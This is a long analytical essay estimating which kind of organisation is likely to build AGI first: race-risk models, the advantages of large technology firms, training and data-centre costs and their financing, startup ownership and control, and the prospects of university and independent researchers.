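The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas for two cases. In the reckless case, enmity is 1, and abandoning all precautions gives a team an advantage equal to the difference in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. In the moderate case, enmity is 0.5 and capability varies five times as much.

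| Case | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 2 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Reckless | 5 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| Moderate | 2 | 0 | 3.0 percent | 9.7 percent |
| Moderate | 5 | 0 | 1.3 percent | 21.9 percent |

More teams usually mean more risk, but in the moderate case, five teams are safer than two when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. The table also shows that knowledge can increase risk, since teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

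When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the team in second place. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 percent risk. A lead of 0.3 gives a 70 percent risk, which halving the enmity would reduce to 40 percent. A third team changes the risk only if it is capable enough to take second place.

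A list, or even a set of shares, does not show the size of that lead. Google could have a 50 percent share because it is far ahead of everyone, or because it is slightly ahead and will probably stay there. The risk would be low in the first case and high in the second.

The risk also depends on which count of teams is used. With no information, an enmity of 1 and the reckless case's range of capability, the risk is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of teams. This gives 99.9 percent for all 1,110 contenders in the LessWrong guess, and 75 percent for the effective number, rounded to 4. The effective number is more sensible, because Google is unlikely to abandon precautions for fear of an enthusiast with a 0.005 percent share. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same prospects before the draw, so their formula only roughly fits such an unequal field.

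Gan finds that extra rivals also change how fast each laboratory works, which conflicts with the share formula's assumption of independence. In the model, identical laboratories decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each gains from arriving early, but its haste endangers them all. Gan sets the model up so that three competing laboratories devote 50 percent of their computing power to this work and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

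| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the final period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
| 3 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| 4 or 5 | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |

Adding a third laboratory makes a large difference, but adding a fifth makes none, because four laboratories already spend as much as the model allows. This result depends on the assumption that total danger at a given speed stays the same however many laboratories there are. If each additional laboratory adds its own danger instead, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

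Arriving first may also be worth less than a winner-takes-all model implies. In Gan's main case, a laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three finish together. Customers can switch to a later product, so the first to build AGI might not end up leading the market. Predicting which company will dominate afterwards therefore requires a separate estimate.

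## Large technology firms

The three-tier guess gave Google half the probability, and Bostrom's favourite, DeepMind, also belonged to Google. People favoured large firms for their money, computing power, data, staff and products that would improve with more general AI. Each was an advantage in 2017, but a newcomer could overcome most of them more easily than it seemed.

### Five reasons to favour large firms

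An earlier LessWrong post, *I know when the Singularity will occur*, gave most of these reasons for declaring that Google had already won the race to the singularity, the point at which an AI improves its own code until it is superintelligent. It said Google had the most computing power, the best collection of AI talent, the largest stores of online and personal data and the biggest library of scanned books. Google was then worth about $300 billion, and the post estimated that anyone starting with $1 billion would be 15 years and $299 billion behind.

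In a later addition, the author admitted to not really believing all this, only that Google was more likely to win than any other single organisation. A reader replied that this was a weak claim, because someone with ten of a thousand lottery tickets may have a better chance than anyone else and still have only a 1 percent chance of winning.

OpenAI came close to being that newcomer, though it never received all of the billion dollars its donors had pledged. By the end of 2025, ten years after its launch, it was using about as much computing power as Google DeepMind. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and DeepMind 1.58 million, with overlapping margins of error. The post had measured the gap by Google's market value, which came mostly from advertising, and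 had assumed that the newcomer would never raise a second billion.

Money was a small barrier to training the leading models of 2017. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of that year, cost $600,000 to train, which many universities could have afforded. Google's wealth mattered more for funding failed experiments, high salaries and years of work with no product to sell.

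Google's lead in computing power was larger, but Google used only part of that power to build AGI. At the end of 2025 it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's share. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran products such as recommendation systems. OpenAI rents its chips and has no other business to share them with.

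Data was the weakest of the five reasons. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and OpenAI trained its early language models largely on web pages that anybody could collect. Later models required far more text. According to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*, GPT-2 learned from about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2019, and GPT-4 from almost 13 trillion in 2023. OpenAI obtained the extra text without owning a search engine or a library of scanned books.

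The argument about staff was better. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost. One reader of the singularity post backed Google because it had hired Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, two leading researchers in neural networks. But staff can leave. Ilya Sutskever, who came to Google in the same deal as Hinton in 2013, left within three years to help found OpenAI. By June 2017 Ng had left Google for Baidu and then left Baidu.

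The argument from products, given in a footnote to the post, is that trying to dominate search should look much like trying to build a superintelligence, whether or not the company intends it. This has some merit, since a perfect search engine would have to understand any question and any document. But before it builds one, a company can earn more by improving its rankings and ad targeting, which do not require general AI. These products also use chips that could otherwise train more general models. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta (formerly Facebook) was dividing its AI chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

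### The case for each firm on the list

The list of 17 came with reasons for including most of its companies. The table separates reasons based on research from those based only on a firm's motive or wealth, and compares them with the projects the GCRI surveys later found.

| Companies | Reason given in the thread | Basis | AGI project active in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Tencent | Work on Go programs | Research | Both |
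| Bridgewater | Software to replace its founder | A real project, but for running one firm | None found |
| Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Oracle | Competition to sell cloud services | Motive | Microsoft only |
| Apple, Samsung | Fear of falling behind in voice assistants | Motive and money | None found |
| Baidu, Alibaba | The same pressures as Google and Amazon | Motive and means | Baidu only |
| Palantir | Military contracts, and the risk of losing work to Amazon | Motive | None found |
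| Salesforce | Money, and the need to keep up | Motive and means | None found |

Google also sold cloud services, but DeepMind was much stronger evidence for including it. The surveys found projects at both companies for which the compiler cited research, but at only two of the ten for which the compiler cited just motive or means. Twelve companies are too few to measure how reliable each kind of evidence is. The Go programs were not strong evidence either, because a firm with no interest in AGI could write one by following DeepMind's published methods.

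The larger problem with arguing from motive is that a company that needs better AI can buy it instead of building it. Apple had the problem with Siri that the compiler described, and in January 2026 it announced that a new version would be based on Google's Gemini models. Samsung had already put Gemini on its phones alongside Bixby. These firms did want more capable assistants, as the thread predicted, but it was a mistake to treat that as a sign that they would build AGI themselves.

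Microsoft and Amazon, which competed in cloud computing, could profit from general AI by renting computing power to its developers. Microsoft therefore invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and each became a major supplier to the company it had invested in.

### The capital-investment argument

The singularity post also makes a more useful argument, which does not depend on Google. It suggests estimating a probability distribution for the amount of capital that will produce the first AI of average human ability. The author expected large investments to dominate, as they had for comparably ambitious projects such as the moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome. A very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and read the genome alone, but nobody did. In a reply to a reader, the author added that the distribution might follow a power law, with a few enormous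 investments outweighing many small ones. If so, the number of lone programmers would hardly matter.

To turn this into a share for large firms, an estimator needs the probability that each level of investment produces the first AGI, and the probability that a large firm is first in each case. The figures below are invented for two forecasters. The first expects AGI to need vast computing power, and the second expects it to need a new idea.

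| Investment behind the first AGI | Chance that a large firm is first in this case | First forecaster's probability | Second forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 10 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 40 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 70 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent |
| Over $10 billion | 90 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent |
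| **Large firms' share** | | **66 percent** | **39 percent** |

The two forecasters agree about what large firms can do at each price, so their disagreement comes entirely from their beliefs about the technical route. The argument favours large investors only if AGI comes from spending more on computers, data and staff. One reply to *I know when the Singularity will occur* rejected this premise, arguing that the hard part was the algorithm and that Google's computers would mainly help once somebody had one, perhaps by letting the AI take off in a day instead of a month.

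The choice of historical examples also affects the answer. No one could have reached the moon cheaply in 1969, so using that example assumes that AGI is also expensive to build. The Wright brothers spent about $1,000 on their first powered aeroplane, while Samuel Langley spent $50,000 of the War Department's money on one that fell into the Potomac. Even the genome fits the argument less well than the author thought. Celera, a company founded in 1998, produced a draft at the same time as the public project for roughly a tenth of the money, though it also used that project's data. Celera still spent about $300 million, so the example supports the claim that a lone genius is unlikely to build AGI first, but not the claim that the biggest spender will.

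Since 2017 the evidence has favoured the first forecaster, because the most capable models have come from developers with huge amounts of computing power. But the table also assumes that the organisation that spends more than $10 billion will already have been rich when the estimate was made. OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, more than 1,600 times as much, according to court testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). If large firms had only a 50 percent chance of being first when AGI costs over $10 billion, because startups could raise the money too, the first forecaster's overall estimate for them would fall from 66 percent to 50.

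### What a leading model costs

A model's cost depends on whether its developer buys the hardware or pays only for using it. Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. Because chips are still valuable after a training run, they counted only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year, so a three-month run uses up about 8 percent. On this basis, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, but buying all the hardware would have cost about $800 million.

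By this measure, the cost of training leading models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, which would take the largest training run past $1 billion by 2027. The trend is more reliable than the figures for individual models, which could be wrong by a factor of three to five. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth rate higher, at 3.5 times a year. It also reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000 times in total. Costs have risen more slowly than compute because chips now do more computation per dollar.

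Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. That is a fifth of the threshold in California's law. The first known model to pass the threshold was Grok 3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the successor to Grok 3, cost $490 million to train and took 246 million hours on H100 chips, or about 102 days on 100,000 of them.

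In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive known run had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. That cost doubled about once a year, more slowly than in either of the trends above. However, developers publish little about their newest models, so the data may omit the most expensive runs.

These figures understate what a new competitor must spend, because a leading developer needs a whole data centre, not just three months of depreciation on its chips. The second half of this table gives Vladimir Nesov's estimates of the cost of the largest training systems, from *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025).

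| Year | What the money pays for | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, final training run | $600,000 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, final training run | $40 million |
| 2025 | Grok 4, training | $490 million |
| 2024 | A leading training system with 100,000 H100 chips | $5–7 billion |
| 2025 | A system with 100,000 newer chips | $7–11 billion |
| 2026 | A system with 400,000 of the newer chips | $35–45 billion |

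Nesov based the 2026 figure on a one-gigawatt site that OpenAI was developing in Abilene, Texas. Later estimates agree with it. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the initial cost of a data centre that size at up to $50 billion, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion for a typical one. Spreading the $38 billion over the equipment's useful life gives about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the servers last only three years.

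### Who can pay

About ten American technology companies could finance a $40 billion system. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia could pay for it from their profits. Oracle would have to borrow, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, can raise the money from investors. Samsung, Alibaba and Tencent could probably afford one too, although American export rules restrict the chips that the two Chinese companies can buy. A few governments could also pay. As a rough estimate, the total number of organisations is probably between 10 and 20.

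Far fewer have built such systems to pursue AGI. In June 2025 Nesov counted five companies with leading training systems that were also trying to develop AGI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He thought a company could easily change its aim, but that the cost was becoming insurmountable for anyone without an impressive record in AI. That may be too strong, since Musk founded xAI only in 2023 and it had a leading training system by the following year. But few founders can raise billions of dollars on their reputation alone, and the same system would now cost several times as much.

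Since 2017 the money has come from more sources than Google's defenders expected:

- **Profits from other businesses.** These paid for most of the chips at Google and Meta, but they are becoming insufficient. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was growing by 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by 23 percent. On those trends, spending overtook cash in the third quarter of 2026. FactSet (2026) expected the five to spend more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year.
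- **Shares and bonds.** Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Private investors funded OpenAI, which they valued at $852 billion by the time of its trial against Musk, as PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports.
- **Customers.** Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.
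- **Competitors.** Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use xAI's data centres.
- **Loans with a supplier's guarantee.** These let a young company use hardware that it could not afford to buy.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the loans work. In November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of this. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion lack this protection and charge 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Other lenders provided about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, and Google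 promised to support the rent payments.

This weakens the capital-investment argument's inference that a need for large investments favours companies that are already large. A developer can now borrow against future sales if lenders believe in its models. But Anthropic got much of its money on good terms because Google and Broadcom backed it, so wealthy firms still influence which newcomers can compete. If Anthropic built AGI first, Google would also profit from selling it chips, but Google would not have won the race in the sense the 2017 guess intended.

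### Why most rich firms did not become leaders

Roughly ten of the 17 entries on the LessWrong list could still afford a leading training system in 2026, but only Google and Facebook owned any of the five laboratories that Nesov counted. The other three belonged to companies not on the list, two of which did not exist in 2017.

Lack of money cannot explain this. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-3, including experiments and the final run, cost about $4 million, and OpenAI credited only 25 people with the work. Every company on the list could have paid for that in 2020. Facebook's AI researchers tried to reproduce GPT-3, but their version came out two years later. The cost of a leading system became a serious obstacle only after OpenAI had spent several years learning how to build large language models.

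Most of these companies did not seriously intend to build general AI. When a reader of the singularity post said that IBM and Microsoft had once looked just as dominant as Google, its author replied that neither company had ever acted as if AI were its goal. IBM had produced two of the most famous AI systems, the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz champion Watson, but each was built for a single game, and IBM followed Watson mainly with products for business customers.

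Leading developers also needed a group of very good researchers working on the same thing. Google had plenty of these researchers but divided them between Google Brain and DeepMind until 2023. The number of people on a project is a poor guide to whether a developer had such a group. Google listed 941 contributors to its Gemini models, compared with OpenAI's 284 for GPT-4, but Cottier and colleagues assume that 428 of the Gemini contributors spent only about 1 percent of their time on the project.

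Meta is the clearest example of a company that needed more than hardware. By the end of 2025 it owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100 chips, more than OpenAI was renting. In the second half of that year it reorganised its AI work around a new laboratory. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages, which suggests he did not think Meta's chips and existing staff were sufficient.

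Finally, a company had to bet heavily on scale before anyone knew it would work. OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, when their computing budget was about $30 million. A profitable firm making the same bet would have had to take chips and engineers away from products that already made money. Waiting and then buying access to somebody else's model was a sensible business decision for most of these firms, but it left them little chance of being first despite their wealth.

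Some of these companies could still become contenders. Epoch AI says it does not know how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models, and the amount could be large. Large technology firms also have the money to decide to compete later than almost anyone else could.

### Cheaper training and downloadable models

Training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, even as leading models get more expensive. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), cheaper training has an access effect, which lets more developers train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, which lets every developer train a better model for the same money. A large investor therefore reaches a new ability first and has moved further ahead by the time a smaller one catches up.

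The delay depends on how quickly training becomes cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If only chips improved, at that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would need almost six years to match what the leader can do today. It would need about two years if better chips and training methods together tripled what a dollar achieves each year. The number of developers past any fixed threshold can therefore rise quickly. Only one known model had passed 10²⁶ operations by February 2025, but Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

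Downloadable models shorten the delay further, because a newcomer can start from one without paying for the original training. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models on several general measures.

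That is close enough to compete for many customers, but a company that stays six months behind will not be first. Downloadable models help a small contender win only if it can add something the leaders lack, such as a better training method, and use it before they copy it. Downloadable models could also reduce the leaders' funding. If customers decided that a free model six months behind the best was good enough, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would earn less, and lenders would have less reason to finance their next data centres. There was little sign of this in 2026. China's six leading AI companies, several of which give their models away, earned only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

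## Startups, university groups and independent researchers

The three-tier guess on LessWrong put startups and university professors in one class and called everyone below them "freaks". An estimate should treat startups, universities and lone researchers separately, because they face different obstacles. A startup can raise billions of dollars if investors believe in it. A university group has ideas and students but can't raise money on that scale, and a lone researcher usually has no staff either. Of the five laboratories that Nesov counted in 2025 as having both a leading training system and the aim of building AGI, all but Meta's began as small new organisations, and none belonged to a university.

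### Would Google buy any startup that succeeded?

Another part of the guess was that Google would buy any professor or startup that made something meaningful. Two recent deals supported this. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, whose only members were Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto. A few months earlier they had trained a neural network on two gaming graphics cards, and it recognised objects in photographs far better than any rival program. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind had no product to sell, and its best-known result was a program that had learned to play Atari video games.

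The prediction held up badly after 2017. Three of the five AGI efforts that Jack Clark listed that July were independent: OpenAI, Vicarious and Nnaisense. Google's parent company bought only Vicarious, in 2022, for a reported $100 million, which was less than investors had put into it. It did not buy OpenAI, the only one of the three that had succeeded.

| Startup | Founded | Position of the large firm | Who controls the startup |
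|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Google bought all of it in 2014 | Google |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Microsoft had about 27 percent in October 2025 | A nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Amazon has about 15 percent and Google 14 percent, without votes | Its founders and a trust |
| xAI | 2023 | SpaceX bought all of it in February 2026 | Elon Musk |

Price is one reason Google stopped at a minority stake in Anthropic. The guess assumed that Google would wait to buy a startup until it had made something meaningful, but by then everyone else can see its value too. Anthropic's offering valued it at around $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google's parent company was worth about $3.5 trillion that week. Competition authorities would probably also have objected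 to a purchase that removed one of Google's main rivals.

Investing early was much cheaper. Google and Amazon lent Anthropic money in return for notes they could later exchange for shares. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the exchange price at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83. A firm that can make such a return without paying all the company's bills has less reason to buy it outright.

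Anthropic's founders could also refuse to sell. Through a jointly owned company, they hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. An amended filing two days before the listing put Amazon's stake at 14.7 percent and Google's at 13.7 percent. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* adds that Amazon's stake would reach 23.8 percent if it exchanged all its remaining notes for shares. Neither company's shares carry votes.

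Large investors can still influence a company they don't control. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it uses them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of its revenue came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop competing models. A supplier that also competes with Anthropic could slow it down by delivering chips late. But Anthropic buys from several suppliers, and any that did this would lose a very large customer.

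Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI came closer to a takeover. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's only cloud provider. By October 2025 it had invested about $13.8 billion. A restructuring that month left it with a 27 percent stake worth around $135 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032.

Money can complicate the question of who has built AGI. Under its original contract with Microsoft, OpenAI could have cut off Microsoft's access to its technology by declaring that it had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to make the claim early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive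 rights, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI would stop sharing its frontier research except where Microsoft needed it to sell products.

Microsoft has since begun to compete directly with OpenAI. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes seven models that Microsoft presented in 2026, including a reasoning model trained from scratch without OpenAI's help. An estimate made now should therefore list the two companies as separate contenders, even though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder.

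xAI did lose its independence, but to its own founder. Musk was already chief executive of both companies when SpaceX bought it, as Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, notes. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It gave xAI a richer parent without changing who was in charge.

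Large firms also hired startups' staff without buying the companies. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and paid to license its technology. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI to rehire Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. These deals are the best support for the 2017 prediction since Google bought DeepMind, though neither startup was leading the race at the time.

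### Who gets the credit

The prediction about Google affects the estimate because it determines whose share a startup's success counts towards. The simplest rule is to credit whoever controls the project when it succeeds. Under that rule, Google would be first if DeepMind built AGI, but not if Anthropic did, even though Google owns a stake in Anthropic.

Crediting owners in proportion to their shares gives different results from the control rule. If Anthropic has a 20 percent chance of being first, the ownership rule gives Google 2.7 of those 20 percentage points and Amazon 2.9, while the control rule gives them none. If OpenAI also has a 20 percent chance, Microsoft's 27 percent stake gives it 5.4 points under the ownership rule. Ownership is the right basis for estimating who will profit. Control is the better rule for questions about safety, because a shareholder with no votes doesn't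 decide how carefully to test a system or when to release it.

Neither rule helps much in deciding whether to support new startups, because that decision depends on where the winning team began. For that purpose, a startup should keep the credit after a sale if the buyer would not have been first without it. For example, if wins were assigned by company name, an AGI built at SpaceX would count as a win for an old company, founded in 2002. But SpaceX had no leading AI laboratory before it bought xAI, so under this rule the credit would go to xAI, which was founded in 2023.

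The origin rule is harder to apply to DeepMind. Google already had Google Brain, where several of the transformer's inventors worked, and without Google, DeepMind would have needed another source of money and chips. If Google DeepMind builds AGI first, the old DeepMind and the rest of Google may both have been necessary. An estimator can avoid most of this difficulty by fixing the list on a particular date. Google owned DeepMind in June 2017, so DeepMind's chances belonged in Google's share.

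The chance that Google will buy a startup needs a separate estimate. Suppose startups have a 15 percent chance of producing the winner, and there is a one in five chance that Google will buy the winning startup before it succeeds. Under the control rule, 3 of the 15 percentage points move to Google. Under the guess that Google would buy every successful startup, all 15 would move.

### The forecast of December 2020

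In a question session on an online forum in December 2020, someone asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, how likely it was that the first transformative AI would come from a company that did not yet exist or had not yet raised Series A funding, usually a startup's first large investment from venture capitalists. Transformative AI generally means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, though the questioner left the definition open.

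The person who replied gave these rough figures:

- about 40 percent for a company that was new in this sense;
- about 40 percent for a company that already existed;
- 20 percent for everything else, such as universities and national laboratories.

Under the origin rule, the 40 percent for new companies included startups that a larger company later bought, as long as the buyer would not otherwise have been first. The respondent thought such a purchase was probably the most likely outcome, because big technology companies act like huge venture capital funds and have computing infrastructure that a startup would struggle to match alone. This is a weaker version of the LessWrong prediction, since any large firm could be the buyer.

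The respondent put the new-company figure at only about 20 percent if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. The overall figure was higher partly because technology companies may not last long, and Google was only about two decades old.

These two figures together imply a third. Let p be the probability that transformative AI arrives within 20 years, assuming that it arrives at all, and let x be the new companies' chance if it takes longer. Then:

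0.2 × p + x × (1 − p) = 0.4

If p is 50 percent, x is 60 percent, and if p is 70 percent, x is 87 percent. If p is above 75 percent, the equation has no valid solution, because x would have to exceed 100 percent. Someone nearly certain that transformative AI would arrive by 2040 therefore could not have adopted both figures, and should have used a figure close to 20 percent.

Anthropic's progress suggests that 20 percent was too low even for an early arrival. The company was founded in 2021, so it counts as a new company, and within a few years it was competing with OpenAI on equal terms. Its founders had worked at OpenAI and already knew how to train large language models. The respondent's reasoning would be sound if each new laboratory started without such knowledge.

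The question's definition of new companies is also broad enough to include startups that already existed in 2020 but had raised little money, so the 40 percent reserved for new entrants in the earlier calculation is slightly too high. OpenAI would have qualified in June 2017, because it was a nonprofit and had never sold shares to venture capitalists.

### University groups

Universities once built most large AI systems, but companies have since taken the lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that universities' share of large-scale machine-learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023.

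Epoch AI's list of notable models included none from universities alone for 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). For 2025 it included one, compared with 87 from industry, five from university-industry partnerships and two from elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Even these counts overstate the universities' potential to build AGI. Epoch AI selects notable models by hand and can include one because it is often cited or historically important, even if it is not powerful. Stanford University contributed to 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025 and Anthropic to 13, but this does not mean that Stanford was twice as likely to build AGI.

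The main obstacle is computing power. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. OpenAI had 600 GPUs in 2017 and now uses the equivalent of well over a million modern ones.

University budgets are far too small to close this gap. American PhD-granting computing departments at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in the latest year that Allen and Taufer report. That would have paid for GPT-4's final training run but left almost nothing for salaries or other projects, and it is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Spending in the bottom quarter of departments had hardly grown, and the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, made about 20 percent fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year.

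Shared national computers help with ordinary research. A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and teachers in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. But such a programme divides its chips among many users, while a leading model needs a huge number of chips working on the same task for months. The most expensive government supercomputers, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while a leading AI company's newest system costs more than fifty times as much.

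Universities still produce many ideas. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examines papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Academic institutions produced 4,851 of these papers and companies produced 1,425. Both groups averaged about eight or nine papers per institution, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

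Universities can supply the basic ideas for systems that companies build. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the intellectual foundations of generative AI first appeared in universities, although companies now dominate the leading research. The research that led to GPT shows how this change happened. In 2014 researchers in Montreal published a technique called attention, which lets a translation program give more weight to the relevant words in a sentence. Google's researchers made attention the basis of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model a year later. Each group could read what the previous one had published, but each step needed more chips than the last.

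A university group could have the last important idea behind AGI without building the first system, so an estimate of who will be first should multiply the probabilities of the two steps. If there is a 50 percent chance that the idea will come from a university, and a 4 percent chance that the same group will then build the first system, the universities' share from this route is 2 percent. The 4 percent is a guess, but there are good reasons for a low number. Academics usually publish, companies can offer their students several times a university salary, and a laboratory with a million chips can test the idea at full size within weeks.

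A professor who kept the idea secret would have a better chance, but would still need money and would probably start a company to get it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for example, developed PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, as doctoral students at Stanford, and founded the company in 1998. A list made before such a move should assign some probability to university spin-offs, which have much better prospects than groups that stay in universities.

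This is a strong reason to split the middle tier of the LessWrong guess. The surveys found 21 university projects among the tier's roughly 60 members in 2017. The illustrative split gives the tier 15 percent, and dividing that equally among projects would give universities about 5 percent. On the evidence since then, 1 or 2 percent would have been more sensible, with most of the rest of the tier's share going to startups.

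### Independent researchers and the history of flight

*Open thread, June. 19* argued for taking independents seriously by comparing AGI to the aeroplane, which many people were openly trying to build before a little-known team succeeded. The comparison is stronger than it first looks because Samuel Langley, the Wright brothers' main rival, had concentrated on engine power. His aircraft's engine produced about 52 horsepower, while the Wrights' produced about 12. Their mechanic built it in the back of a bicycle shop in around six weeks.

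The brothers had concentrated on how a pilot balances and turns an aircraft, a problem that Langley largely neglected. They worked out a method with kites and gliders. When published figures for the lift of a wing turned out to be unreliable, they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. They beat Langley's better-funded team because they understood the problem better.

The commenter had already pointed out Google's strength. A more general objection to the comparison is that the Wrights could test their ideas for a few hundred dollars, with equipment they made themselves. If a working AGI needs a data centre, an independent researcher may have the right idea but be unable to show that it works.

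Rivals can also copy an idea much faster now. For several years after 1903 many people did not believe that the Wrights had flown, and nobody matched their control of an aircraft until about 1908. An AI researcher who published a better training method today would expect the large laboratories to try it within days.

Two studies of major inventions suggest that dismissing independent inventors would have been a serious mistake for much of the twentieth century. In *The Sources of Invention* (1958), John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman studied about 60 major inventions, most of them from the twentieth century, and classed more than half as the work of individuals. The economist Daniel Hamberg later examined 27 major inventions from 1946 to 1955 and traced only seven to the laboratories of large companies.

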